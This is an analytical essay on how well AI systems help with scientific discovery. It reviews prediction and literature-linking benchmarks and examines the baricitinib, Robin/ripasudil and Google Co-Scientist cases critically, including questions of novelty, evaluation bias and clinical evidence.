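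Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, had GPT-4 forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions, and compared its forecasts with those of 119 human experts. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effect sizes, and the experts' pooled forecasts had a correlation of 0.87. The two were nearly tied, whereas BrainBench's models beat individual experts by 18 percentage points. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the result shows that a pooled panel can nearly match a model that might well have beaten most of the panel's members individually. GPT-3.5, one generation older, reached a correlation of only 0.07.

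Specialists also have knowledge that the models in these tests lacked. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combined human and model answers on 100 BrainBench questions written by GPT-4, weighting each answer by the confidence of the person or model that gave it. Adding one human to any team of one to three Llama 2 models improved the team's accuracy, even though the humans were less accurate than the models. Pairing a model with a human also worked better than pairing it with another model.

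This worked because people and models found different questions difficult. In the original BrainBench study, the difficulty of questions for people and for models had a correlation of only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between models. Without the confidence ratings, the teams with a human no longer had a reliable advantage. Yáñez and colleagues deliberately used models that were not the best on BrainBench, and warn that a much stronger model might gain little from a human partner.

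### Choosing the inspiration

The other benchmarks assume that a discovery often combines a known problem with knowledge from elsewhere. In the pipe example, the problem is why coated pipes fail early under farmland, and the useful knowledge is in the soil scientists' paper on fertiliser and salt. Such a benchmark would hide the paper that made the connection, give a model the problem and a large set of other papers, and test whether it picks the soil paper.

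*MOOSE-Chem* (2024) did this for chemistry. Chemists took 51 papers published in 2024, most of them in leading journals, and divided each into a background question, its "inspirations" and the resulting hypothesis. An inspiration is an earlier paper that contributed something chemists had not previously linked to the question. The researchers gave GPT-4o, which had trained on text only up to October 2023, the question and the titles and abstracts of up to 3,000 chemistry papers, including the real inspirations.

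The model read the papers in small batches and kept a few from each, then repeated the process on the ones it had kept. Once it had cut the pool to 4 per cent of its original size, the shortlist contained more than three quarters of the real inspirations. A random shortlist of that size would contain about 4 per cent of them.

*ResearchBench* (2025) extended the test to 12 disciplines and more than 1,000 papers from 2024. A language model divided up the papers, and experts checked a sample. At the same 4 per cent cut-off, GPT-4o found about 46 per cent of the inspirations, much lower than in chemistry but more than ten times the chance level. The difference from chemistry may be partly because the pool included papers on subjects close to the question as well as unrelated ones, which made wrong answers harder to rule out.

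These hit rates suggest that a model can often recognise a useful connection. But a shortlist of 4 per cent of 3,000 papers still contains 120, and the model must pick the right one and work out how to use it. Suppose the right paper makes the shortlist 75 per cent of the time, the model picks it in half of those cases, and it builds the correct hypothesis in half of the cases where it picks the right paper. It would then reach the discovery about 19 per cent of the time.

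The pool also makes the task easier because it is guaranteed to contain the answer. A corrosion engineer who knows that one of 3,000 papers explains why her pipes are corroding has a much easier search than one who doesn't know whether to look outside her field. MOOSE-Chem's pool contained only chemistry papers, so many of its inspirations came from another part of chemistry.

Babaei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MAIL*, removed the prepared pool. Their system writes its own queries to search three databases of scientific papers, starting with papers from one period and moving on to later ones. In each round it selects useful papers, drafts or revises a hypothesis, criticises the draft, and uses the criticism to decide what to search for next. They tested it on MOOSE-Chem's papers and on a new set of unusually novel ones. They report that it recovered more of the original papers' central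 ideas and methods than the other systems they tried, and that experts gave its hypotheses the highest overall scores for scientific quality.

The searches return only papers from before the discovery, but the training data for a language model trained in 2025 or 2026 probably includes MOOSE-Chem's 2024 papers. GPT-4o's training data could not have included them. A high score from a recent model on these questions is therefore weak evidence.

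### Idea-Catalyst

Different fields use different words for the same thing, which makes it harder for a model to search across them on its own. *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration* (Kargupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) presents Idea-Catalyst, a system designed to address this problem.

The user gives it a research problem in a sentence or two. It breaks the problem into questions and writes each one twice, once in the field's own terms and once in plain words that could apply to any field. For a project on collaboration between people and AI, one question is how a system should decide when to take the initiative and when to defer to its user. In plain words, the question becomes when to exercise control and when to withhold it.

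Idea-Catalyst then searches the home field to see which questions researchers have already answered. For each open question, it chooses distant fields where researchers might have faced the same difficulty and searches them using those fields' own vocabulary. It drops a field unless most of the papers it finds there are relevant. In the collaboration example, it found psychological research on how people working together shift between leading and following. Finally, it restates its findings in terms of the original problem, turns them into short proposals, and ranks the proposals by comparing them in pairs.

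To test this, Kargupta and colleagues used 400 problems from papers whose authors had taken an idea from another field. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each proposal with the published idea and chose the better one. The table shows how often it preferred the system's top-ranked proposal. Like the system, the guided search looked at papers from the home field and then from distant ones, but it didn't break down the problem or restate it in plain words.

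| System | Novelty | Usefulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses fields freely | 13.50% | 35.50% | 30.50% |
| Guided search of both fields | 68.00% | 70.25% | 72.25% |
| Idea-Catalyst | 83.25% | 65.75% | 71.25% |

Idea-Catalyst did best on novelty. The simpler guided search was slightly ahead on usefulness and overall, but Idea-Catalyst had a small lead on both when the researchers averaged over each system's top three proposals. Idea-Catalyst's analysis of the home field made little difference to novelty. Without it, the top proposal still won 82 per cent of the novelty comparisons, but its usefulness score fell to 61 per cent.

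The model that chose fields freely mostly picked ones close to the problem's own. Nearly all the problems came from computer science and related subjects, and 947 of the model's roughly 1,200 top proposals drew on computer science. A model may contain a great deal of knowledge about psychology and still not apply it to a computing problem unless something directs it to. This fits the two-hop experiments, in which models often failed to combine facts that they could recall separately.

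The win rates are hard to take literally. Idea-Catalyst runs on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, and the judge rated its top proposal above the published idea 71 per cent of the time. It seems unlikely that such a model produces better ideas than most of the scientists in the sample. A more plausible explanation is that the comparison favours the system. The published ideas were summaries that Qwen3-14B had extracted from abstracts, without any experimental results, while the system could describe its own proposals at any length. The scientists had also made their ideas work well enough to publish, which the judge did not take into account.

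Six PhD researchers who tried Idea-Catalyst on problems from their own work were less impressed. They rated its proposals 3.22 out of 5 for novelty and 3.00 for usefulness, and complained that they were wordy. They rated the relevance of its questions higher, at 4.00. The group was small, but its members knew the problems well. Their ratings suggest that the system is better at helping researchers think about a problem than at solving it.

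Neither the judge nor the researchers could tell whether a proposal was true. An idea may be novel because anyone who knows the other field can see that it is wrong. To find out whether Idea-Catalyst's advantage in novelty leads to better results, somebody would have to carry out a random sample of its proposals and a sample from the simpler system, then compare the results.

### No test of both

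BrainBench and the test by Wen and colleagues compare models with specialists, but their questions don't require combining findings from different fields. MOOSE-Chem, ResearchBench and the Idea-Catalyst test involve distant connections, but they don't measure how well specialists would do at the same task. No benchmark yet seems to measure whether models are better than specialists at combining knowledge across fields.

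Such a test should not be very hard to build. Researchers could take discoveries from the past few months that combined two fields, and give the background questions and the pool of papers to specialists from each field, to a panel, and to a model whose training ended before the discoveries appeared. The specialists would have to be unaware of the results, which would rule out many of the best ones. A team whose members can talk to each other would also be worth including. Even then, as with time slicing, a model would get no credit for a different hypothesis that was also true.

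## Two drugs found by joining literatures: baricitinib and ripasudil

In two cases, people used AI systems to connect published findings and proposed an existing drug for a different disease. Doctors tested baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, against COVID-19 in randomised trials with more than 10,000 patients. Ripasudil is an eye drop for glaucoma. Researchers have proposed it for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, but have tested it for that purpose only on cells.

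### From a viral entry route to an arthritis pill

In January 2020, scientists at BenevolentAI, a drug discovery company in London, began looking for approved drugs that might treat the new coronavirus. They used the company's knowledge graph, which linked drugs, proteins, genes and diseases. According to *The AI-Assisted Identification and Clinical Efficacy of Baricitinib*, software had extracted many of these links from published papers, and others came from dozens of databases. Algorithms estimated how reliable the links were and whether they were causal, and filled some gaps in established knowledge.

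The argument for baricitinib starts with how the virus enters a cell. It attaches to ACE2, a protein on the cell's surface, and the cell may then fold that patch of membrane inwards and carry the virus inside, a process called endocytosis. This process is partly controlled by AAK1 and GAK, which are kinases, enzymes that control other molecules by attaching phosphate to them. *Oral antiviral treatments for COVID-19* explains that AAK1 modifies a protein that binds the cargo, while GAK helps position clathrin, which coats the pocket of membrane. A drug that blocked these kinases might keep the virus out of the cell.

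The findings needed to connect baricitinib to viral infection had already been published. *Kinase Inhibitors as Potential Therapeutic Agents in the Treatment of COVID-19* describes earlier experiments in which sunitinib and erlotinib, two cancer drugs that inhibit AAK1 and GAK, acted against dengue and Ebola in cultured cells. Another group had reported in 2016 that baricitinib binds strongly to AAK1, according to *Recent progress in discovery of novel AAK1 inhibitors*. Rheumatologists, however, were using baricitinib because it inhibits JAK1 and JAK2, two kinases that relay inflammatory signals. Few rheumatologists or virologists had reason to read the other field's papers. In the ABC model, AAK1 would be the bridging term between an arthritis drug and a viral infection.

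Peter Richardson of BenevolentAI and his colleagues published the proposal in a letter to *The Lancet* on 4 February 2020. The graph contained 378 AAK1 inhibitors, of which 47 were approved drugs and six bound AAK1 strongly. Richardson's team ruled out sunitinib and erlotinib because the doses needed would cause serious side effects in sick people. They thought an ordinary dose of baricitinib would be enough to inhibit AAK1 and might also reduce inflammation.

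The software mainly helped by gathering links from far more papers than the team could have read in a few weeks. The scientists alternated between the graph and their own expertise, a method that members of the company later called "expert-augmented". The scientists decided that viral entry was worth blocking and judged which side effects a COVID-19 patient could tolerate. Their work was closer to Swanson using a much better version of Arrowsmith than to a machine making a discovery by itself.

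Laboratory measurements then supported part of the argument. *Mechanism of baricitinib supports artificial intelligence‐predicted testing in COVID‐19 patients* gives the concentration at which baricitinib occupies half of each kinase as 8.2 nanomolar for AAK1 and 120 nanomolar for GAK. Its figures for a daily dose of 4 milligrams imply an average of about 27 nanomolar of free drug in the blood. A drug at concentration C occupies roughly C/(C + K) of a kinase, where K is the half-occupying concentration, so baricitinib would occupy about 77 per cent of AAK1 but only 18 per cent of GAK. The real figures are probably lower, because inside a cell the drug competes with ATP, the molecule from which kinases take their phosphate. An ordinary dose could therefore plausibly inhibit AAK1 but would affect GAK much less.

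### What happened to the patients

There was also good reason to think baricitinib could make an infection worse. It inhibits the JAK kinases, which the body uses to respond to interferon gamma, and interferon gamma helps clear viruses. *Understanding Viral Infection Mechanisms and Patient Symptoms* recommends giving baricitinib for only 7 to 14 days for this reason. As with indomethacin and Alzheimer's disease, some published links suggested the drug could help and others suggested it could do harm.

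The early clinical reports were encouraging but weak evidence. *Adverse Cardiovascular Effects of Anti-COVID-19 Drugs* describes two studies. In one, 12 patients with mild or moderate COVID-19 improved while taking baricitinib. In the other, patients on the drug were less likely to die or need intensive care than a comparison group. Neither study assigned patients at random, so the treated patients may have had better prospects from the start, but three large randomised trials followed.

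| Trial | Patients | What researchers compared | Main outcome | Deaths within 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | Remdesivir with baricitinib or a placebo | Median recovery in 7 days with baricitinib, 8 without | 5.1% with, 7.8% without |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | Standard care with baricitinib or a placebo | Worsened or died: 27.8% with, 30.5% without | 8% with, 13% without |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | Usual care with or without baricitinib | Deaths within 28 days | 12% with, 14% without |

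ACTT-2, a trial run by a US government institute, added baricitinib to the antiviral drug remdesivir. Patients given baricitinib recovered only a day faster overall, but the sickest patients not yet on a ventilator gained more. *The 15-Months Clinical Experience of SARS-CoV-2* reports that patients on high-flow oxygen or non-invasive ventilation recovered in 10 days with baricitinib and 18 without. Serious adverse events were also less common with baricitinib (16 per cent compared with 21), which eased the worry about weakened immunity. The difference in deaths was small enough to be due to chance.

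COV-BARRIER, sponsored by the drug's manufacturer, Eli Lilly, had the opposite pattern. Baricitinib had no statistically significant effect on the main outcome, which combined death with the need for more breathing support, but the death rate was clearly lower among patients who took it. Deaths alone were a secondary outcome, so the lower death rate needed confirmation.

In RECOVERY, a British trial, the death rate was 13 per cent lower with baricitinib (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 23 per cent), or about 12 fewer deaths for every 1,000 patients treated. About 95 per cent of the patients were already taking corticosteroids such as dexamethasone, so the benefit was in addition to that of standard anti-inflammatory treatment. When the RECOVERY researchers pooled their data with eight earlier trials of JAK inhibitors, the death rate was 20 per cent lower with these drugs.

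The US Food and Drug Administration authorised baricitinib for emergency use with remdesivir in November 2020 and dropped the remdesivir requirement in July 2021. In May 2022, it fully approved the drug for adults in hospital with COVID-19 who need oxygen or a ventilator. The BenevolentAI letter seems to have influenced the ACTT-2 trial, since the trial's published report introduces baricitinib as a drug that AI algorithms had predicted might be useful, whereas Swanson could not say that his work had influenced the fish oil and magnesium trials.

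### The right drug, perhaps for the wrong reason

The scientists at BenevolentAI correctly predicted that baricitinib would help. They also predicted that it would work partly by keeping the virus out of cells, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

A drug that blocks viral entry should help most in the first few days of illness, but in ACTT-2 the largest benefit was in patients who were already very ill. The typical patient in the trial had been ill for eight days before joining, by which time the amount of virus is usually falling and the immune response is doing much of the damage. The virus can also enter lung cells without endocytosis, by fusing directly with the outer membrane with the help of the enzyme TMPRSS2, and a drug that acts on AAK1 would not be expected to prevent this.

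Timothy Hoang and colleagues addressed the question more directly in an experiment on rhesus macaques (*Cell*, 2021). They infected eight animals and gave four of them baricitinib from the second day. The treated animals had less inflammation and lung damage than the untreated ones, but about as much virus in their noses, throats and lungs. Four treated animals are too few to rule out a small antiviral effect, but a large one would probably have been visible.

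Tofacitinib, another arthritis drug, also inhibits JAK kinases but, according to *Mechanism of baricitinib*, does not bind AAK1 or GAK strongly. In a Brazilian trial with 289 patients, 18 per cent of those on tofacitinib died or developed respiratory failure within 28 days, compared with 29 per cent of those on a placebo. If tofacitinib works without the predicted antiviral effect, baricitinib probably doesn't need it either. Dexamethasone and tocilizumab, which reduce inflammation in other ways, also prevented deaths.

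Some evidence favours the antiviral route. Justin Stebbing, who had signed the original letter, and his colleagues reported that baricitinib reduced infection in lab-grown miniature human livers, which they attributed to its effect on AAK1 and related kinases. Ruxolitinib, which inhibits the same JAK kinases as baricitinib but was not expected to inhibit AAK1 at tolerable doses, failed in a trial with 432 patients. However, that trial used a low dose, and relatively few of its patients were severely ill. Most, and possibly all, of baricitinib's benefit seems to come from reducing inflammation.

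A successful prediction supports a proposed mechanism only if the drug would probably have failed had the mechanism been wrong. Baricitinib had two actions, and either could have produced the result. The trials therefore give little reason to expect that other AAK1 inhibitors will work against viruses. Sunitinib has the same link to viral entry as baricitinib, so the graph supported both drugs on that point. The scientists favoured baricitinib, which turned out to work, because of their judgement about side effects and their interest in inflammation.

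If inflammation was what mattered, specialists were not far behind BenevolentAI. Haematologists in Wuhan began enrolling patients in a small trial of ruxolitinib on 9 February 2020, five days after its letter appeared. They must have planned the trial earlier, and some doctors were already using the drug for other disorders in which the immune system overreacts. In March, British doctors recommended in *The Lancet* considering JAK inhibitors, among other treatments, for patients with severe inflammation.

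The search therefore probably got the general idea published only days or weeks before clinicians would have published it themselves. It may have mattered more for the choice of drug. Without the letter, doctors might have concentrated on ruxolitinib, found no benefit at a low dose, and lost interest in the whole class of drugs.

### How Robin chose its candidates

BenevolentAI's scientists took part in every stage of their search. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, tried to automate more of the process with a system called Robin (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, *Robin*, 2025). Robin coordinates three programs based on language models. Crow makes short searches of the literature, Falcon writes longer reports, and Finch analyses experimental data.

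The researchers gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration (AMD), which is the more common form of AMD and has few treatments. Dry AMD involves the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the eye's light-sensing cells. The light-sensing cells continually shed worn-out tips, and the epithelium swallows and digests them. This swallowing, called phagocytosis, works less well in people with AMD.

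Robin wrote general questions about the disease, and Crow answered them using 151 papers. From these answers, Robin proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a laboratory test for drugs that act on it. A language model compared the proposals two at a time, and the winner was a plan to increase phagocytosis in the pigment epithelium. After Crow reviewed about 400 more papers, Robin listed 30 existing drugs and other compounds that might do this. Falcon wrote a report on each, and the candidates were then compared two at a time.

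Thirty candidates make 435 possible pairs, and the system judged 300 of them, chosen at random. It then ranked the candidates with a standard statistical model in which each candidate has a strength, s, and candidate i beats candidate j with probability s(i)/(s(i) + s(j)). The system found the strengths that best fit the wins and losses, so a candidate got more credit for beating a strong rival than a weak one.

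Human experts compared pairs of Robin's earlier suggestions, and another model turned their choices into instructions for the judging model. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten candidates were also in the experts' top ten. The judge was also more consistent than the experts, choosing the same candidate in 88 per cent of repeated pairs, compared with their 61 per cent. This probably helped it to reject bad ideas. But a judge that imitates experts' preferences may also reject the unusual ideas that experts overlook, and a system would need those ideas to outdo the experts.

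The researchers tested five of the top candidates on ARPE-19, a standard line of human pigment epithelium cells. They treated the cells for an hour, added beads that glow only in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed, and measured how brightly each cell glowed three hours later. Robin's proposed test used the shed tips of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used the beads they had available. The test therefore measured how much the cells swallowed in general rather than how well they handled the material they deal with in the eye.

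Finch's analysis of the measurements showed that one candidate, Y-27632, had increased phagocytosis. This laboratory chemical inhibits Rho kinase (ROCK), which helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin then recommended measuring which genes had become more or less active in the treated cells, and used the results of the first drug tests to suggest more drugs. The researchers tested ten of these, including ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

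Robin proposed the mechanism, the test and the drugs, a larger share of the work than BenevolentAI's graph had done. But people chose the disease, the particles and the doses, and decided how many candidates to test. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) were therefore generous in calling the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven" in their announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*. According to Ghareeb and colleagues, Finch also relied heavily on instructions written by specialists. Robin used its tools in nearly the same order every time, so Ghareeb and colleagues eventually rewrote it as a fixed sequence of steps.

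### A sevenfold increase, or less than twofold

In Finch's analysis, ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold compared with untreated cells, whereas a human scientist who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues describe only one difference between the methods, an extra step to remove background signal, and they say that the background was minimal, so most of the gap remains unexplained. They could run Finch many times and take the consensus, but this would not correct an error that most of the runs shared.

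Ripasudil also did better than Y-27632, and Ghareeb and colleagues present this as evidence that Robin improves its hypotheses as it goes. But they used 100 micromolar of ripasudil and 20 of Y-27632, the highest concentration they found in the literature for each drug. Ripasudil is also the more potent ROCK inhibitor. In published biochemical tests, it halves ROCK activity at less than a thousandth of the concentration used here, and at that dose it probably inhibits other kinases too. The researchers acknowledge that a proper comparison would need several doses and longer treatment.

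The gene measurements came from cells treated with Y-27632, not ripasudil. The most interesting change was a threefold increase in the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of cells. Fatty deposits build up under the pigment epithelium in AMD, so pumping out more fat might help. The increase was far too large to be random noise, but the researchers measured the gene's RNA and did not report whether the cells pumped out more fat. They also note that any treatment that makes cells swallow more might have the same effect. A large genetic study had already linked variants of *ABCA1* to AMD in 2016.

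*Nature* published a revised version of the work in May 2026. In an update to the announcement, Rodriques and colleagues report that it confirms the result in pigment epithelium cells from human donors, which are better evidence than a long-established cell line. They also describe another of Robin's proposals, an experimental drug called KL001 that acts on the body's daily clock. The proposal has some logic, because phagocytosis in the eye peaks soon after morning light appears. As far as they know, nobody had suggested the mechanism before, and KL001 has never been given to people.

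### Who had already linked ROCK to the disease

The strongest criticism of the ripasudil result was that it was not new. Tran reports in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that scientists discussing the preprint pointed to earlier work proposing ROCK inhibitors for AMD. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said anyone in the field would have known this was a meaningful hypothesis. The FutureHouse team replied that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed them for dry AMD, and that the idea would have been very hard to reach without their system, though they agreed it was not a bold leap. Andrew White, a co-founder of FutureHouse, took the comment that the idea was obvious in retrospect as a sign that people believed it.

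The earlier papers partly support each side. Tran cites a 2017 review by Yamaguchi, Nakao and colleagues, *Rho-Kinase/ROCK as a Potential Drug Target for Vitreoretinal Diseases*. The review covers AMD and emphasises the growth and leakage of blood vessels, along with inflammation and scarring. Vessel growth and leakage are the main problem in wet AMD, and Ghareeb and colleagues had already acknowledged in their preprint that others had suggested ROCK inhibitors for that form.

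Other papers are closer to Robin's idea. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues had already looked for compounds that make these cells swallow more (*A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, 2020). Mao and Finnemann studied rat cells that cannot swallow shed tips because they lack a receptor called MerTK, a defect that also causes an inherited form of blindness (*Acute RhoA/Rho Kinase Inhibition Is Sufficient to Restore Phagocytic Capacity*, 2021). To swallow a shed tip, a cell first builds a cup of protein fibres under it. Untreated cells built cups under 9 per cent of the tips attached to them. Cells treated with Y-27632 built cups under 80 per cent and swallowed 2.6 times as many tips as untreated cells.

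Robin had also found a paper showing that Y-27632 helps human pigment epithelium cells that swallow poorly, and Ghareeb and colleagues traced Robin's original suggestion to this paper. Robin therefore only had to connect this known effect with a disease in which the same cells fail. Switching from Y-27632, a laboratory chemical, to ripasudil, an approved drug that inhibits the same enzyme, was another short step.

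The paper that most weakens the claim that Robin's idea was new came out in November 2024, six months before the preprint. In *Thrombospondin 1 Mediates Autophagy Upon Inhibition of the Rho-Associated Protein Kinase Inhibitor*, Catral, Tse and colleagues (2024) named ROCK as a potential target for treating AMD. They reasoned that blocking ROCK would help the pigment epithelium break down waste, and found that a ROCK inhibitor increased the number of waste-disposal compartments in ARPE-19 cells by 56 per cent. They do not limit their proposal to dry AMD, but they discuss waste and deposits rather than leaking vessels. Robin's idea is still new only as a proposal to treat dry AMD with a ROCK inhibitor, and ripasudil in particular, because of its effect on phagocytosis.

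The combination behind ripasudil is less impressive than the one behind baricitinib, because the literature on ROCK and phagocytosis and the literature on AMD concern the same layer of cells, and a specialist in those cells would probably read both. Silvia Finnemann, who co-wrote the 2021 rat study, is one such specialist. Her name is not on the preprint but is on the published version, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues' *A Multi-agent System for Automating Scientific Discovery* (2026). Her involvement suggests that a leading specialist thought the idea was worth pursuing, but it doesn't show whether she or others had already considered it for dry AMD without publishing it.

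Nobody has compared Robin with such specialists either. The assay takes a few hours once the cells have grown, so it would be fairly easy to ask several researchers for ten drugs each and test their lists alongside Robin's. The comparison would also show how often a competent guess succeeds. Robin produced hypotheses for ten other diseases, but the preprint reports no laboratory tests of them, so Robin's success rate is unknown.

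### What a cell assay leaves open

Even if ripasudil does make pigment cells swallow more, this might not help patients. Mao and Finnemann note that when these cells don't fully digest what they swallow, they accumulate a fatty residue that much evidence suggests is harmful. Patients whose cells digest waste poorly could be worse off if those cells took in more of it. The activity of genes involved in breaking down waste also changed in the cells treated with Y-27632, which is hopeful, but a longer experiment would have to measure the residue itself.

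It is also unclear how much a ROCK inhibitor can help cells that still work. In Mao and Finnemann's experiments, Y-27632 made a large difference when the cells lacked MerTK or the molecule that activates it, but it did not increase the number of cups in normal cells with a working signal. Pigment cells in AMD are probably somewhere in between. The drug would also have to reach these cells at the back of the eye, and eye drops deliver much less of it there than to the front, where glaucoma drugs act.

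According to Nature Asia, the researchers say the treatments would need preclinical tests and clinical trials. No animal study or trial of ripasudil for dry AMD seems to have appeared since the preprint. The same issue of *Nature* included a paper on Google's Co-Scientist, another system that has proposed new uses for existing drugs.

COVID-19 research showed that a drug can work in cells and still fail in patients. In early 2020, hydroxychloroquine stopped the coronavirus from infecting monkey kidney cells, partly by interfering with endocytosis, the route into cells that BenevolentAI hoped to block with baricitinib. It did not work in human lung cells, which the virus can enter by another route, and it later failed in large trials. Baricitinib might have failed too if its effect on endocytosis had been its only benefit. Trials in thousands of people showed that it saves lives, although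 its mechanism is still disputed. For ripasudil, researchers have measured one step in a proposed mechanism and do not yet know whether the drug would help patients see.

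## Google's Co-Scientist and the question of who already knew

Co-Scientist, the Google system that appeared in *Nature* alongside Robin, writes and ranks research hypotheses. Google DeepMind (2026) presents it as a partner for researchers who need to "connect disparate facts", as Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's. In its best-known test, Co-Scientist proposed an answer that a group of microbiologists had already confirmed by experiment but had not yet published. The group could check the answer immediately instead of waiting years, as time slicing can require. But much of the answer was in papers the system could read.

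### A tournament of hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of programs, called agents, that all run on Google's Gemini 2.0 model with different instructions. A scientist types in a research goal, and a generation agent searches the web and drafts hypotheses. A reflection agent criticises each draft as a peer reviewer would. A ranking agent pairs the hypotheses and has the model debate which is better. An evolution agent then combines, simplifies or extends the winners for the next round. A meta-review agent looks for patterns in the criticisms and debates and passes them to the other agents.

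The ranking uses Elo ratings, as chess does. If two hypotheses have ratings A and B, the first should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so a hypothesis with a 200-point lead should win about 76 per cent of the time. After each debate, points move from the loser to the winner, and, as in Robin's ranking, beating a strong rival counts for more.

Gemini judges which hypothesis wins, whereas in chess the rules settle it, so a high rating means that Gemini often favors a hypothesis. Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones. The later hypotheses may have been better, or only better at winning debates, since the meta-review agent gives the other agents feedback on what tends to win. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings aren't based on independent ground truth. They also tested the ratings on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice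 science questions, and found that higher-rated answers were more often right. This is reassuring, but Gemini may have learned the answers to many such questions in training, and it can't have learned there whether a new hypothesis is true.

The comparison with people has the same weakness. Seven biomedical researchers set 15 problems from their own fields and wrote down their best guesses. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually got higher ratings than the experts' guesses, but the ratings came from its own tournament. On 11 of the problems, the experts also ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, barely better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

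### How an island reaches a new species

José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail largely determines which bacteria the phage can infect.

Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called phage-inducible chromosomal islands, which use phages to spread. When a phage becomes active in the cell, the island copies itself and travels to other bacteria in particles made from the phage's parts. Doctors care about these islands because they can carry genes for toxins and antibiotic resistance. One family, the capsid-forming islands (cf-PICIs), makes its own heads and takes only the tails from phages.

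Penadés's group wanted to know why identical cf-PICIs occur in different species, such as *Escherichia coli* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, when a phage can usually infect only a narrow range of bacteria. Their experiments showed that cf-PICI heads can leave a cell without tails and then pick up tails from phages of different species. A head made in one species can therefore deliver its DNA to another if it picks up the right tail.

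Before publishing this, the researchers asked Co-Scientist why cf-PICIs, unlike similar elements, are common across so many species. They gave it a page of background and two papers, one describing the discovery of cf-PICIs and the other a method for finding such elements in bacterial genomes. Two days later the system had produced five research topics. Its top-ranked idea was that the islands' heads interact with tails from a broad range of phages. The other topics were how the islands insert themselves into different chromosomes, whether they enter cells by unusual routes, how other phages and the environment affect them, and whether they spread in some other way, such as by direct transfer between bacteria.

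Penadés told the BBC in February 2025 that he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and that the company said it did not. He said having the hypothesis at the start would have saved his group years of work. He also thought the other four suggestions made sense, and his group had started working on one it had never considered.

### How much was already in print

The dispute is mainly about one of the two papers the researchers supplied. Penadés's group published it in 2023 as *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. *New Scientist* pointed to the paper in March 2025 and concluded that the system had received everything it needed to find the answer.

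Earlier papers, all free to read online, contained other parts of it. *Phage-inducible chromosomal islands are ubiquitous within the bacterial universe* (Fillol-Salom, Martínez-Rubio and colleagues, 2018) reported that such islands occur widely in the large group of bacteria that includes *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, and travel in phage-like particles. *Hijacking the Hijackers*, a 2019 paper from the same group, mentions very frequent transfer both within and between genera. A 2022 review, *Phage-mediated horizontal gene transfer and its implications for the human gut microbiome*, notes that the islands can use several different phages as helpers. Biologists have also known that phage heads and tails can join outside a cell since 1966, when Robert Edgar and William Wood mixed those of one phage in a test tube and got working viruses.

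None of these papers states the conclusion. According to *New Scientist*, the researchers thought in 2023 that the islands could take tails only from phages in the same cell, and later found that they could also pick up tails outside it. Penadés replied that everything had been published, but in pieces, and that the system had put them together. This is a fair description of undiscovered public knowledge. But the pieces all came from the study of phages and the elements that exploit them, and several came from Penadés's own laboratory, so a specialist would not have needed another field's journals to combine them.

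The question also contained a strong hint. The researchers asked why cf-PICIs spread more widely than similar elements, so the answer was likely to involve a difference between the two. The best-known difference, stated in the title of the 2023 paper, is that cf-PICIs take only tails from phages. Anyone who also knows that tails determine which bacteria a phage can infect needs only one more inference to suggest that cf-PICIs use tails from many phages.

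The researchers had not taken that step in 2023, perhaps because of their assumption about tails in the same cell. Co-Scientist may have identified the assumption as unnecessary, or it may have failed to account for the restriction and been right by luck. Its proposal is also broader than what the group found. Gottweis and colleagues summarise the first topic as investigating interactions between the islands' heads and many kinds of tail. The summary does not mention heads leaving the cell without tails, which was the surprising part of the group's finding.

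News reports compared the system's two days with the group's ten years, which included experiments and much of the basic research on the islands. The system produced only a hypothesis, and Gottweis and colleagues themselves say it was building on decades of research. A fairer comparison would have been to give a few phage biologists from other laboratories the same page, the same two papers and two days. That would have taken little effort, but it is too late now that the answer is in print.

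The group knew the answer before it asked the system the question, but some later accounts also reverse this order. *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* presents the case as a hypothesis that the system generated and that experiments then validated. Knowing the answer helped the group check the system's response, but it also meant that the background material and the wording were chosen by people who already knew the answer.

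### Leukaemia and liver fibrosis

In two other tests, nobody had the answer in advance. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs that might kill the cancer cells. Oncologists reviewed its top 30 candidates and chose five for testing. In the laboratory, three of them (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) stopped leukaemia cells from growing.

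These three were not new ideas, and Gottweis and colleagues describe them as drugs with existing evidence. Binimetinib had already been through a small clinical trial in leukaemia patients, where it did little when given alone. The researchers therefore also asked for candidates that nobody had tested against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, worked. It blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress. Other scientists had already studied IRE1α in this leukaemia with different drugs, according to Co-Scientist's own review, which rated the idea's novelty as moderate.

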